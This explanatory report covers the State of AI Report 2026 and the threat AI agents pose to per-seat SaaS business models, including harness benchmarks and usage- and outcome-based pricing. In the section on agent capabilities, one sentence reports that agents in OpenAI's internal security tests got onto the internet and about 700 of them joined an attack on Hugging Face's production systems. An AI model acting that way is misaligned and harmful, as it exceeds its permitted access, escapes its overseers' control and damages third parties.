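# The threat to software companies in the State of AI Report 2026

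## What is the State of AI Report, and which software business is under threat?

The State of AI Report is a free review of artificial intelligence research, industry, politics and safety, and has appeared every year since 2018. It comes from Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in young AI companies in the United States and Europe. The ninth edition came out on 8 October 2026, in a year when investors had begun to doubt one of the most profitable businesses of the previous two decades. That business is software as a service (SaaS), in which companies pay a monthly or yearly fee to use software that runs on the seller's computers. Shares in SaaS companies fell steeply in February, and the press called the fall, and the fear behind it, the "SaaSpocalypse".

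### The report and its author

Nathan Benaich, who founded Air Street Capital, edits the report. His *State of AI Report*, a reference page on the project's website, lists Ian Hogarth as co-author of the editions up to 2022; Benaich has been the sole author since. Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report* website lists 156 pages for the first edition and 313 for the 2025 edition. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a detailed Korean summary from a community of AI programmers, counts 244 slides in the 2026 edition.

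A set of companion web pages regroups those slides into nine topics: AI progress, agents, computing infrastructure, AI business, robotics, science, policy, safety and forecasts. Each page has a short essay, a list of findings, downloadable tables of evidence, and sources with the date each was last checked. PyTorchKR notes that the pages often include warnings about what a number does not measure, for instance that a government's pledge is not yet spending. None of the topics is solely about software companies. The launch essay discusses them in one paragraph, within its passage on the business of running AI models.

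Most of the figures come from other sources, including the research group Epoch AI, the AI laboratories and market-data firms, so their reliability depends on those sources. Benaich selects the figures and adds personal commentary, much of it written in the first person in the launch essay, *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026). Benaich thinks people who get little value from AI mostly have a "human skill issue" and need hands-on help choosing their tools.

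Benaich has invested in AI companies since 2013, which is relevant to a question about who will lose revenue to AI. The project's State of AI page calls the report independent, and Benaich states that no AI vendor or laboratory sponsors it. But its publisher, Air Street, invests between $500,000 and $10 million in a company at a time, in fields that include developer tools and "vertical" software, meaning programs for a single industry. Such start-ups gain when customers leave older suppliers. The holdings that Benaich names in the essay are less relevant to this question. Wayve, for example, works on driverless cars, and Profluent works on protein design. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a review of the 2025 edition, noted that Benaich acknowledged conflicts of interest without specifying them.

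Air Street also grades its own past forecasts. Of the 59 it made in the 2018 to 2024 editions, it counts 31 as hits, 8 as partly right and 20 as misses. It did best on industry, with 75% right, and much worse on investment, with 38%. Its ten forecasts for 2025 produced two hits, five partial results and three misses, which lowered the overall share of hits from 53% to 48%. The future of software companies involves both industry and investment, since it includes their revenue as well as their share prices.

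Two other reports have similar titles but no connection to Air Street. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) presents an annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey, and the *2026 State of AI Report* (ICONIQ, 2026) comes from another investment firm.

### How companies came to rent their software

Until about 2000, a company usually paid once for a perpetual software licence and installed the program on its own computers. It then paid a yearly maintenance fee, often around a fifth of the licence price, for corrections and support. New versions came out every few years, and customers who were content with the old one could skip them. The seller's income was therefore uneven. It had to start again each January to find buyers for new licences, and if a few large deals slipped into the next quarter, its results looked terrible.

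Salesforce, which started in 1999, instead let customers use its program for tracking sales contacts in a web browser. They paid a monthly fee for each user. Customers didn't need their own servers, and Salesforce could update the program for everyone at once. Older software companies followed over the next fifteen years or so. Adobe, for example, announced in 2013 that it would sell new versions of its design programs only by subscription.

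The switch costs a seller money at first. Suppose a customer who would have paid $1,200 for a licence now pays $40 a month. The payments take 30 months to reach the old price, and during that time the seller's revenue looks worse. After that, the subscription brings in more than the licence would have, as long as the customer stays.

Most sellers of business software charge by the seat, which is the right of one named person to use the program. The Next Web's *AI-native spending surged 94 per cent. Traditional SaaS grew at eight* describes the pricing model the industry relied on for two decades, in which customers buy one licence for every employee who needs access. A customer with 400 users at $50 each a month pays $240,000 a year. If it hires 40 more people who need the program, it pays another $24,000 a year, and the seller earns this without any extra sales work.

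Software companies charge per user, or "seat", because both sides can count users, whereas a program's value to a customer is hard to measure and would be disputed. Bigger customers have more users, so a bank pays more than a dental practice for the same product. That seems fair to most buyers, and they can budget for it in advance. But the number of seats measures the people who do the work rather than the work itself. Hardly anyone had reason to care about the difference while software needed a person at the keyboard.

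### Why investors liked it

The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, in *科技投資人示警：AI吞噬，SaaS黃金時代將終結* (2026), attributes the fortunes people made from SaaS to high gross margins, steady subscription income and the difficulty of leaving for customers. The argument over AI is about whether these advantages will last.

SaaS companies measure their steady income as annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscriptions in force on a given date. The customer with 400 seats adds $240,000 to ARR on the day the contract begins. A company with $100 million of ARR on 1 January can expect roughly that much revenue over the year before it sells anything new, minus whatever customers cancel and plus whatever seats they add. Investors paid high prices for that predictability. But ARR can overstate future income, because it includes contracts that customers have already decided not to renew.

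Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the product. For rented software, that cost is mostly computers and customer support. Writing the program is expensive, but serving each additional customer costs very little, so established SaaS companies have commonly had gross margins of 70 to 80%. PitchBook's *SaaS Is Dead, Long Live SaS* (2026), a research note for investors, treats a gross margin below 60% as a warning sign and advises lenders to software companies to tie their loan conditions to it. Gross margin leaves out spending on programmers and salespeople, and many SaaS companies have reported high gross margins while losing money. AI features also lower gross margin, because the seller must pay for computing each time a customer's request goes to a model.

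Switching costs also discourage customers from leaving. These are the money, time and risk of moving from one product to another, and they are highest for a system of record, the program that holds an organisation's authoritative data, such as its accounts or customer list. To replace one, a company has to move years of data without corrupting it, retrain staff, and reconnect every program that reads from it, often while the old system is still running. A somewhat better or cheaper rival is seldom worth that. PitchBook counts switching costs and integration into customers' workflows among the protections that established sellers still have in the age of AI.

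Some people who profited from the traditional software business model now doubt it. Andrew Wilkinson, a co-founder of the holding company Tiny, has spent years investing in and buying software companies. 自由時報 reports that he wrote a long social media post on 30 November 2026 arguing that the traditional software business may have reached its end. The post is opinion rather than financial evidence, but Wilkinson owns such companies and has little to gain from disparaging them.

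### What AI agents are, and what they can do

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task of many steps by using tools and other software. The model only produces text. A program around it supplies a goal and a list of tools, which might include a web browser, a company database or an email account. The model writes a request to use a tool, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model reads the result and writes its next request. This repeats until the agent finishes the task or gets stuck. The agent's success depends a good deal on the program around the model. In a controlled study that Benaich cites, better tools, context and feedback raised the success rate of an older model, GLM-5.1, from 52.5% to 65.5% on 100 programming tasks, with no change to the model.

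A coding agent is an AI agent that writes code, runs it and uses the error messages to correct it. In autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent works overnight on the code that trains an AI model. It tests each change in a five-minute experiment and keeps those that help. People other than programmers also use such agents. Benaich cites an OpenAI study in which use of agents grew fastest among non-programmers, in fields such as law, sales, recruiting and marketing, though from a low starting level. Companies buy many of their business software licences for employees in these departments.

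By late 2026, agents could do long stretches of skilled computer work. Benaich cites an internal Anthropic index in which Claude models led 26% of the company's measured research and development on AI models in August, up from under 1% in February, with researchers setting the tasks and supervising. During OpenAI's internal security tests, agents got onto the internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack that broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents had already scored 66.3% on a test of operating everyday programs in 2025, compared with 72.35% for people, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). Companies' use of agents lags behind these abilities. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, up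 from 27% a year before, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Unreliability is a large part of the reason. Almost half of the companies that ICONIQ surveyed still needed a person to step in on at least 30% of their agents' tasks, most commonly because a multi-step job broke down partway.

### Fewer seats, or no sale at all

Agents could reduce the number of seats that customers pay for, because fewer people need to open a program if an agent updates the customer list or files the expense claims. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Marc Andreessen made a dire software prediction 15 years ago*, reports that software analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley, led by Keith Weiss, described the fear in February that AI will make workers more productive, so employers will need fewer of them and buy fewer subscriptions. The customer with 400 seats that halves its staff would pay $120,000 a year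 instead of $240,000, even if it relied on the program as much as before. Customers could also cut seats without dismissing anyone, if employees asked one agent to fetch data and carry out tasks across many programs and never opened the programs themselves. The user would then deal with the company that makes the AI model, and the seller's software would run in the background.

AI coding threatens software companies' sales. These companies were protected in large part because their products took years and many programmers to write. When coding agents reduce that work, a customer may decide to build its own version, and a new rival can build a competing product and charge less. Weiss's team listed "do it yourself" software among investors' main worries, but also thought that the market had overreacted and that established sellers would use the same technology.

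These dangers may affect different companies. An agent that updates a customer list still requires software to store the list, so the seller of such a system of record could keep every customer but lose most of its seats. A customer that builds its own replacement ends the whole contract, even if it hasn't cut any jobs. Agents pose little threat to a simple program with few users because it has few seats to lose, but it may be the easiest kind to copy.

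## What does the report say about software companies?

The 2026 edition covers software companies mainly by discussing how capable AI agents are, what makes them more capable, and who has begun to use them. Eight months earlier, when shares in subscription software companies were falling, Benaich had made an argument about those companies in Air Street's monthly newsletter.

### The argument of February 2026

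Among the main findings that Air Street Capital lists for its 2025 edition, those about business concern companies starting to pay for AI tools and the building of enormous data centres. None concerns the threat to software companies. By February, the threat had its own headline in that month's newsletter, Air Street Press' *State of AI* (2026): "Software stocks crater as agentic AI rewrites the playbook".

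In January, Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent that works through a computer's ordinary screens and files, so it can carry out business tasks that involve several programs. Anthropic then released add-ons for marketing, finance and legal work. According to the newsletter, investors had seen AI as a way to make office workers more productive, but almost overnight they began to think it might replace the software those workers used. Soon afterwards, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within minutes of each other. Anthropic's model, Claude Opus 4.6, could coordinate teams of agents working in parallel.

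Benaich argues that agents threaten the predictable revenue that led investors to pay high valuation multiples (prices relative to revenue or profit). If someone can rebuild the main work of a legal, finance or marketing department around AI at a fraction of the cost, the customer has a reason to leave when its contract ends. The software company would still collect the payments already under contract, but investors could no longer count on renewals many years ahead.

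As evidence, the newsletter notes that software companies were trading at their lowest prices relative to earnings in ten years, although their current business was strong. Benaich took this as a sign that investors had lowered their estimate of "terminal value", the part of a company's worth that comes from profits in the distant future. For example, suppose a company earns $100 million a year, and investors discount future profits by 10% for each year they have to wait. The company is worth $1 billion if they expect the profits to last forever, but about $614 million if they expect the profits to stop after ten years.

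This reading could explain why share prices were low while results were good, but so could others. Investors might have overpaid for software companies earlier, or demanded a higher return for holding any risky share. And even if Benaich is right about what investors feared, their fear could have been mistaken. He leaves that question open in the newsletter and proposes judging the sell-off by the companies' next results, which would show either customers leaving or growth speeding up. That test is sensible but slow. A few good quarters wouldn't settle the question, because a customer that decided in February to replace a program might keep paying for it for two more years under its contract.

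Benaich also discloses a financial interest in this argument. Benaich writes in the newsletter that Air Street has been investing "for quite some time now" on the thesis that legal, finance and marketing work is being rebuilt around AI. This is more specific than the general conflicts of interest Benaich had acknowledged before. Air Street stands to gain if other people believe the argument. That doesn't make it wrong, but company accounts deserve more weight.

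The same issue reports that OpenClaw, a free personal agent, had spread very fast and that some employees were already running it on company computers. Workers could therefore take up agents before anyone in purchasing had made a decision. But the issue also describes security problems that give reason to doubt that companies would hand over their work quickly, and that would probably keep a finance director from giving such an agent access to the accounts. The networking company Cisco examined 31,000 add-on skills for such agents and found that 26% had at least one security flaw. Other researchers found more than 1,800 installations that exposed passwords, access keys or chat histories.

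Air Street Press also describes a controlled trial in which Anthropic had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar code library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those who used the assistant weren't significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later test of understanding and correcting the code. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations learned nearly as much as those who worked alone. The trial involved an assistant rather than an agent that does the whole job, and models have improved a great deal since. Still, a company that replaces a rented program with its own needs someone who understands the code well enough to maintain it.

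### Better tools for the same model

By October, Benaich was writing less about investors' fears and more about how to get good work out of agents. The launch essay calls the leading models' abilities "spiky", meaning that a model can be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one. Benaich also found Claude Opus 5 worse than Opus 4.6, though Opus 5.5 was good again. A software company that builds a model into its product therefore can't assume that each upgrade will improve the product.

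Benaich's remedy is better tools and context, and the evidence for it is the GLM-5.1 study. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls the program around a model its "harness". The harness selects the model's input at each step, checks what the tools return, and controls when to try again or stop. The model keeps no information from one step to the next except what the harness includes in its input.

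Suppose an agent is correcting a billing program, and its test run crashes without an error message. A good harness reports the crash at once, but a poor one returns an empty result. The model may mistake that for success and build further changes on the fault. A better model would make fewer mistakes to begin with, but it still couldn't respond to a crash that the harness didn't report.

Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real faults in open-source programs. An agent solves a task if the program passes its tests after the agent changes the code. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, solved 52.5% of the tasks in one harness, 56.5% in another and 65.5% in the third. With only 100 tasks, a score could shift by about five points depending on which tasks the researchers happened to draw, so the gap between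 the two lower scores may mean little. The 13-point gap between the lowest and highest scores, which Benaich quotes, is harder to attribute to chance.

The paper argues from results like these that, on long tasks and among leading models of similar ability, the harness often matters as much as the model or more. Public rankings give this some support. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding test, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another when they all used the same harness. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it ran instead in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. More tools do not always help. At the software company Vercel, one agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% after its developers cut its tools from 15 to 2.

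Benaich concedes that GLM-5.1 is an older model but says "the principle holds". Other tests from 2026 only partly support this. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), the closest match to the original experiment, tested GLM-5.1 and two other models in seven harnesses, with 350 tasks per combination, repeated three times. It again found substantial differences between harnesses, but the size of the difference depended on the model. The nanobot harness trailed the best by 10.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash and by only 2.1 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

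Stronger models seem to benefit less from elaborate harnesses. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compares such harnesses with a very simple one, mini-SWE-agent, on SWE-bench Verified. OpenHands added 13.6 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score but only 5.5 to that of its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. SWE-agent added 9.6 points to the older model's score and 4.1 to the newer one's. DeepSeek's models followed a different pattern, so the trend may not hold generally.

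The result that fits Benaich's claim least well is for GLM-5.3, a newer model in the same family as GLM-5.1. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested it on 642 coding tasks in three harnesses, one of which gave it only a command line. Its accuracy barely changed across the three. The same was true of Kimi K3, but Inkling did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in one harness than in the other two. Zhang and colleagues used different tasks and harnesses, so the two experiments are not a clean before-and-after comparison.

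The harness could change the cost even when it made no difference to accuracy. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (the small units of text AI companies charge for) per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. A software company that halves its tokens per finished task roughly halves what it pays for the model, which improves its gross margin without a price increase.

These experiments all test programming, but most people who rent business software do other work. *ShellBench* (2026) tests agents on everyday tasks, and there the model mattered far more. Across eleven models run in five harnesses, the model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores and the harness for 0.36%. The rest came from harnesses that suited some models better than others. The model's share was so large partly because the test mixed small and large models, but among the five highest-scoring models, the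 model still accounted for 65.6% and the harness for 16.5%.

Zhang and colleagues had said that a result of this kind, on long tasks and with comparable models, would refute their thesis. This result doesn't quite do so, because the five models were not very close in ability. Their scores in a given harness typically spanned 15.2 points. The average scores of the top three, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were within 1.1 points, while changing the harness typically moved the score of one of the top five models by up to 9.9 points. A company that has narrowed its choice to the best few models may therefore gain more from improving the harness than from choosing carefully among them.

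For software companies, the practical issue is who gets paid when an agent does the work. An established seller is well placed to build a good harness for its own field, because its program already holds the customer's records and the rules for changing them. If the harness contributes a lot to the result, the seller has something valuable to charge for. But if a plain harness does almost as well, more of the value lies in the model, and a customer could connect a general-purpose agent to its data instead. The tests suggest that the seller's contribution is real but may shrink as models improve. This is an inference from test scores, since the experiments didn't involve any buying or selling.

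Benaich expects many of the current weaknesses to disappear as models and harnesses improve together, with AI doing some of the improving. According to the essay, agents already automate a useful part of AI research, but nobody has yet demonstrated sustained improvement without human direction.

### Agents outside the programming department

The essay's other evidence is the OpenAI study in which agent use grew fastest among non-programmers. Benaich reproduces a chart from the study that tracks the use of Codex, which OpenAI sells as a coding agent. He concludes that helping non-programmers use these tools is a much larger opportunity than the name "coding agent" suggests.

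Two of the fields in the study, law and marketing, were also on Benaich's February list of work that newcomers could rebuild around AI, so the growing interest in agents there gives the argument some support. That support is limited because a small group of users can grow quickly without adding many people. For example, if the number of lawyers using a tool rises from 1,000 to 5,000 in a year, it has grown fivefold, but a rise from 100,000 programmers to 150,000 adds far more users. In addition, OpenAI makes Codex and benefits from reports of its popularity.

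The finding, as Benaich presents it, covers who uses agents but not what those people did with their other software. A recruiter might use Codex to sort applications and cancel a subscription to a program that did the same job. The recruiter might instead use it to pull candidates' details from the company's recruiting database, which the company would still need. Both would appear in the study as growth among non-developers, but only the first would cost a software company money.

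### Where "software apocalypse" comes from

The phrase comes from the press, which used versions of it months before the report appeared on 8 October. In June, the Taiwanese technology site TechNews asked in *SaaS 末日說不攻自破？* (2026) whether the theory of a SaaS "doomsday" had already collapsed. In August, Battelle (2026) used "SaaSpocalypse" in *AI Is Just (Currently Bad) Software* as a word readers would know. The Hong Kong outlet etnet used the "software apocalypse" framing in November. Air Street's own heading for the February sell-off was "The $300B dislocation".

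People use the word for two different things. Battelle, a technology writer, uses it for the fall in software shares, which had certainly happened. TechNews uses it for a theory about the future of the business, and reports that well-known figures in the industry thought the theory was out of date and expected software companies to benefit from AI. One of the people it cites is Orlando Bravo, founder of the private equity firm Thoma Bravo, which has made its money by buying software companies. The fall in shares shows that many investors took the theory seriously, but it isn't independent evidence that the theory is true.

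Battelle also rejects the theory. He thought it "ludicrous" that a company could ask a chatbot for a new supply-chain system and get one, because AI was unreliable on complicated tasks and very hard to connect to a company's existing systems. The objection about reliability gets weaker with each generation of models, but customers' existing systems change much more slowly.

He also recounts talking to a friend who has bought and sold software companies for most of their career. The friend thought such companies were cheap, but hesitated to buy because everything written about the industry said it was finished. This is only one anecdote, but it illustrates how talk of an apocalypse could itself keep share prices low for a time.

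In his February newsletter, Benaich wrote that revenue expected far in the future is no longer safe, that current business remains strong, and that the market may have overreacted. This is more modest than the press's phrase, and it could describe a software company that is still growing.

### Air Street's forecasts

Air Street Capital's score for the ten forecasts in the 2025 edition depends heavily on how one counts the five that were partly right. Only 20% were fully right, but the score rises to 45% if each partly right forecast earns half a point. Air Street publishes its long-run record on both measures. Adding the 2025 forecasts lowers the long-run score to 48% on the strict measure, but only from 59% to 57% on the more generous one.

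Neither figure is much of a guide to Air Street's judgement about software companies, because Air Street has seldom tested that judgement in public. The successful forecasts that Benaich picks out in the launch essay include Nvidia's failure to buy the chip designer Arm and the arrival of an open model that beat OpenAI's o1. The forecasts that Air Street discusses at length in essays on its website cover subjects such as scientific discovery by agents, opposition to data centres, Chinese AI laboratories and AI regulation by American states. None of those essays is about selling business software. The closest is about whether agents will do people's shopping, with a 5% share of online sales as the test.

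One of the misses is still relevant. Air Street had expected Apple to lead in AI that runs on people's own devices, but Apple later agreed to pay about $1 billion a year for Google's Gemini models. In its review, Air Street described the forecast as the right trend with the wrong company. A forecast about agents and office software could go wrong in the same way. Agents might take over as much of the work as Benaich expects, but the money might still go to established software sellers rather than the start-ups in which Air Street invests.

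## How could AI agents undermine the per-seat subscription?

Established software companies can keep their revenue only if they charge for something customers still need once agents do the work. Most charge by the seat, and PYMNTS's *ServiceNow, SAP and Workday Make AI Agents Pay to Play* (2026) points out that a single agent can send a program thousands of requests in a day without adding a seat. The software company's computers then do more work, while the customer's bill stays the same or shrinks.

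### From fewer users to a different supplier

When a customer asks a retailer about a late delivery, an employee might open the customer-service program, find the order, check where the parcel is, write a reply and close the case.

Now an agent takes over the easy questions. The retailer keeps some staff for the hard ones and doesn't replace those who leave. The seller's revenue doesn't change until the contract comes up for renewal, when the retailer counts its users and buys fewer seats. The cut in seats may be proportionally smaller than the work the agent takes over, since someone still has to deal with its failures.

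The agent also changes how the retailer uses the program. Without using a screen, it can request an order record through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets one program send requests to another. IDC's *The Agent Takeover* (2026) argues that agents need access to data and reliable connections, not a well-designed dashboard. IDC predicts that sellers who fail to adapt will become "infrastructure". When few staff open a program, replacing it requires less retraining and so costs less, but the cost of moving the data doesn't fall.

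*软件股的AI焦虑又来了，Astra成了新变量* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, quotes someone in the software industry who makes the same distinction. In this person's view, a company's core data and systems would be hard to displace overnight, but the screens employees use to reach them and prices that assume manual work are more exposed. The article appeared days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's suggested uses for the model included updating customer records and filling in online forms, which people now use paid seats to do.

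Once staff give their instructions to an agent, the agent's seller has a closer relationship with the customer than the seller of the underlying software does. PitchBook describes how Sierra and Decagon, two start-ups that sell customer-service agents, connect their products to the tools a company already has. The company will probably judge the agent by its results and take its next request and the budget for it to the start-up.

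Established sellers can offer their own agents, and most large ones do. But Fortune (2026) described in February how they could face competition from the agents of companies such as Anthropic while automation also reduces the number of seats. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* adds that a seller of seats has a conflict of interest, because the better its agent works, the fewer seats its customers need. Sierra suggests that buyers ask such a seller how much their seat bill will shrink. This is a fair question, although Sierra benefits from raising it because it doesn't depend on seats.

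### What happens to revenue and profit

In a hypothetical example, a customer pays for 1,000 seats at $100 each per month, or $1.2 million a year. After adopting agents, the customer renews only 600 seats, and the seller loses $480,000 in annual revenue. If the seller offers an agent at $2 a task, it needs to sell 240,000 tasks a year to recover that revenue.

This is 600 tasks a year for each seat the customer dropped, or between two and three per working day. A customer service worker would handle far more, so the volume looks attainable, but profit is harder to recover. Suppose serving the seats costs 20% of seat revenue and each task costs the seller $1 of inference, the computing needed to run the model.

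| | 1,000 seats | 600 seats, agent from another company | 600 seats and 240,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat revenue | $1,200,000 | $720,000 | $720,000 |
| Agent revenue | $0 | $0 | $480,000 |
| Cost of serving seats | $240,000 | $144,000 | $144,000 |
| Cost of inference | $0 | $0 | $240,000 |
| Gross profit | $960,000 | $576,000 | $816,000 |
| Gross margin | 80% | 80% | 68% |

With 240,000 tasks, revenue is back at $1.2 million, but gross margin has fallen from 80% to 68% and the seller earns $144,000 less gross profit. It would have to sell 384,000 tasks to earn its old gross profit of $960,000. Its revenue would then be 24% higher than before the customer cut any seats, and its gross margin would be about 65%. A company that is replacing seats with agents can therefore report growing revenue while earning no more than it used to.

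Gross margin can also be misleading. If the customer buys its agent from another company, the seller's gross margin stays at 80% even though its gross profit falls by 40%.

The result depends heavily on the price of a task and the cost of inference. If inference falls to 50 cents a task and the price stays at $2, gross margin recovers to 78%. But rivals' costs fall too, and if competition pushes the price down to $1, the same 240,000 tasks bring in $240,000 and the seller's total revenue is 20% below where it started.

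The seller could instead raise the price of the remaining seats. It would need about $67 more a month from each of the 600 users, a steep increase on $100 unless the seats come with something new.

### Paying for use

Usage-based pricing charges customers for the computing, data or AI work they use. Sierra traces it to sellers of computing infrastructure, such as Amazon, whose customers pay more when they use more computing power or bandwidth. Salesforce, which did much to establish per-seat pricing, now also charges for its agents by usage.

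Salesforce's price list for those agents, *Agentforce Pricing*, offers 100,000 "Flex Credits" for $500, or half a cent each. A standard action costs 20 credits (10 cents) and an action during a voice call costs 30 (15 cents), according to Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026). The 10-cent price was still current in November, according to Jitendra Zaa's practitioner's guide, *Salesforce Agentforce Credits & Cost Model* (2026).

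In one of Salesforce's examples, a shopper asks where an order is. The agent identifies the shopper from an email address and retrieves the order. These two actions cost 20 cents. A company that gets 20 such questions a day would pay $120 a month. A phone call to change a reservation takes four voice actions, so it costs 60 cents.

Salesforce also sells its agents at a flat $2 a conversation. At that price, the question about the order costs ten times as much, and the flat price is cheaper only for conversations with more than 20 standard actions. To explain why it introduced credits, Salesforce compares a lawyer who charges $300 an hour with a neighbour's teenager who mows the lawn for $30. A single price for every conversation suited customers with one repetitive task, but not those who wanted agents to do many different tasks.

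Salesforce's price list also still includes seats. An add-on that gives employees unmetered use of agents costs $125 a month per user, and the most complete packages start at $550. With credits, $125 would buy 1,250 standard actions, so Salesforce takes on the risk that some employees will use far more. In the invented example, the seller could replace its lost $480,000 if 320 of the remaining 600 users took the add-on, though it would still have to pay for their inference. A seller can thus lose many seats and keep its revenue if the remaining customers value the agents enough to pay for them.

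Other companies are adding usage meters to existing subscriptions. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agents are changing how businesses pay for software*, reports that Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira, scheduled billing for most of its new meters to begin on 3 December. These count AI credits, steps in automated workflows and some of the customer requests that an agent resolves without human help. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, dropped a flat price for some AI requests in June and began charging by the token, according to CIO Dive.

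When customers pay for use, an inefficient agent costs them more than an efficient one. An agent that takes six actions to do a three-action job doubles the bill, and the customer pays for the actions even if the job fails. Budgeting is also harder than with seats, where a company with 1,000 of them knows in January what it will pay by December. Tuvey (2026) argues in an opinion article, *Why consumption pricing is breaking SaaS procurement*, that consumption charges make costs unpredictable for buyers. Salesforce sends spending alerts and charges no penalty for exceeding the agreed allowance. But unused credits expire at the end of the subscription term, so a cautious customer can still pay for credits it never uses, much as it could with seats.

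A seller that charges per action gives up some of the predictable income that made subscriptions attractive, because customers can cut their use in any month. It also has less incentive to make its software efficient, since if its engineers find a way to do a job in two actions instead of three, the customer's bill for that job falls by a third. The Information's *How Salesforce Is Overhauling the Way It Charges for AI* presents the company as evidence of how complicated the move away from subscriptions may be.

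### Paying for results

Outcome-based pricing avoids that problem by charging for each finished result, however many steps it takes. In July, Salesforce began selling Help Agent, a ready-made customer-service agent, for $2 per issue it resolves. Salesforce says there is no charge if the customer asks for a person or gives negative feedback.

Intercom, which sells customer-service software, launched its Fin agent in early 2023. Fin's price page, *Get the #1 AI Agent*, lists a price of 99 cents for most outcomes, with a minimum of 50 outcomes a month, and $9.99 when Fin identifies a promising sales prospect and passes that person on. Intercom doesn't charge for seats when Fin runs on another company's customer-service program, such as Salesforce's. Companies that also want Intercom's own program pay from $29 a month for each seat. Intercom therefore charges by the outcome for its agent and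 by the seat for its other software, and it can earn revenue from the agent even when a customer pays a rival for seats.

An Intercom executive recalls in Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* that early users were reluctant to pay for something that might not work. Charging by the conversation tended to start an argument about how low the price could go. Passing on the cost of the model would have meant explaining how much margin Intercom added. Charging by outcome let customers check what Fin had resolved and decide whether it was worth the money. Bills were still hard to predict. Stripe, which supplies Intercom's billing system, says some users struggled because the number of conversations changed with the seasons.

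The buyer and seller also have to agree on what counts as a result. Fin counts an issue as resolved if the customer doesn't ask for more help after its last answer, which could include a customer who simply gave up. Fin also charges when it completes a procedure that the buyer has set up to end with a handoff to an employee, so a paid outcome can still leave work for the staff. Salesforce promises not to charge when someone "walks away unhappy", but its fuller explanation mentions only people who give negative feedback or ask for a person, and many unhappy customers do neither. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* predicts haggling over definitions.

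The seller pays for inference on every attempt but earns money only on the successful ones. Salesforce reports that its agents have handled 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site and resolved 70% of them. At $2 a resolution, that would bring in $1.40 per inquiry. If each attempt cost $1, as in the invented example, gross margin would be about 29%, and at a success rate of 50% it would be zero. The seller therefore has a strong reason to improve its agent, and also a reason to prefer customers whose questions are easy.

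Sierra sells on similar terms but adjusts them to the job. It usually charges nothing when an agent hands a case to a person, and it may charge by the conversation when the agent only greets and routes customers. Sierra publishes no rates, but Fin's *Sierra AI Pricing* says that it negotiates them with each customer and charges $50,000 to $200,000 for setup. Fin competes with Sierra, so it has an interest in making Sierra look expensive.

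PitchBook is much more optimistic about what sellers can earn. It expects them to move from about $1,200 a year per seat to about $10,000 per automated workflow, because the customer would be replacing a $75,000 salary as well as a subscription. In the invented example, 48 workflows would make up for the 400 lost seats. But customers will also compare an agent's price with the prices of other agents. At $2 each, 5,000 resolutions cost $10,000, while Fin's published price for the same number is $4,950. Salesforce has agreed to buy Fin, which would remove one source of pressure on its own price. It expects to complete the deal in the quarter that ends in January 2027.

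### Gartner's $234 billion

Gartner, which sells research and advice to technology buyers and sellers, uses the term "agentic arbitrage" for agents completing tasks across several systems, so that people have less need to use each system's own screens. Gartner (2026) forecast on 1 July that up to $234 billion of spending on enterprise applications would be open to such arbitrage between then and 2030. By 2030, it said, this would amount to roughly 20% of what companies spend on applications they rent as a service.

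Gartner's figure is an upper limit. In its announcement, Gartner doesn't explain how it calculated the figure or give its assumptions about how many seats customers will cut, how fast agents will spread or what they will cost. The two numbers together imply total spending of about $1.17 trillion, but it's unclear from the wording whether that covers one year or several.

Gartner expects established sellers to take some of the $234 billion from their own older products and new companies to take another part, so the forecast does not mean that established sellers will lose the full amount. The customer in the invented example moved $480,000 from seats to tasks. Under Gartner's definition, that sum would presumably count as exposed even if the same seller collected it as task fees.

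George Brocklehurst, the Gartner analyst who presented the forecast, calls the change "less an apocalypse and more of a metamorphosis", but also an existential threat to sellers who keep relying on seats and dashboards. Channel Dive reports that he expects software spending to grow by roughly 12% through 2030 even as budgets move. He also estimated that about 70% of the products sold as agents are "agent-washing", meaning that they lack the abilities the name implies. If so, many customers will find it hard to cut seats until they have better agents. The forecast supports the view that a large part of the market could change hands or change form, but it is weak evidence for any particular amount of lost revenue.

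### Charging agents for access

An agent that updates a customer record needs access to the record and permission to change it, and the company using the agent will want to know afterwards which agent changed what. Established software companies have provided all this for human users for years, so they can try to charge customers for providing it for agents too.

In February, The Information's *Agent Toll Gates* (2026) reported that the chief executive of HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, had suggested "toll gates" to make money from agents' access to customer data. ServiceNow, whose software companies use to manage IT requests and other internal work, announced one in May. Outside agents must go through a layer called Action Fabric to use data in ServiceNow's programs. The Information later reported that ServiceNow counts how often they do so and charges the customer. According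 to PYMNTS, the charge depends on the number of operations an agent completes. CIO's *ServiceNow's AI control tower offers hazy view of spend* (2026) reports that subscriptions include an allowance of units called "assists" and that customers can pay for more.

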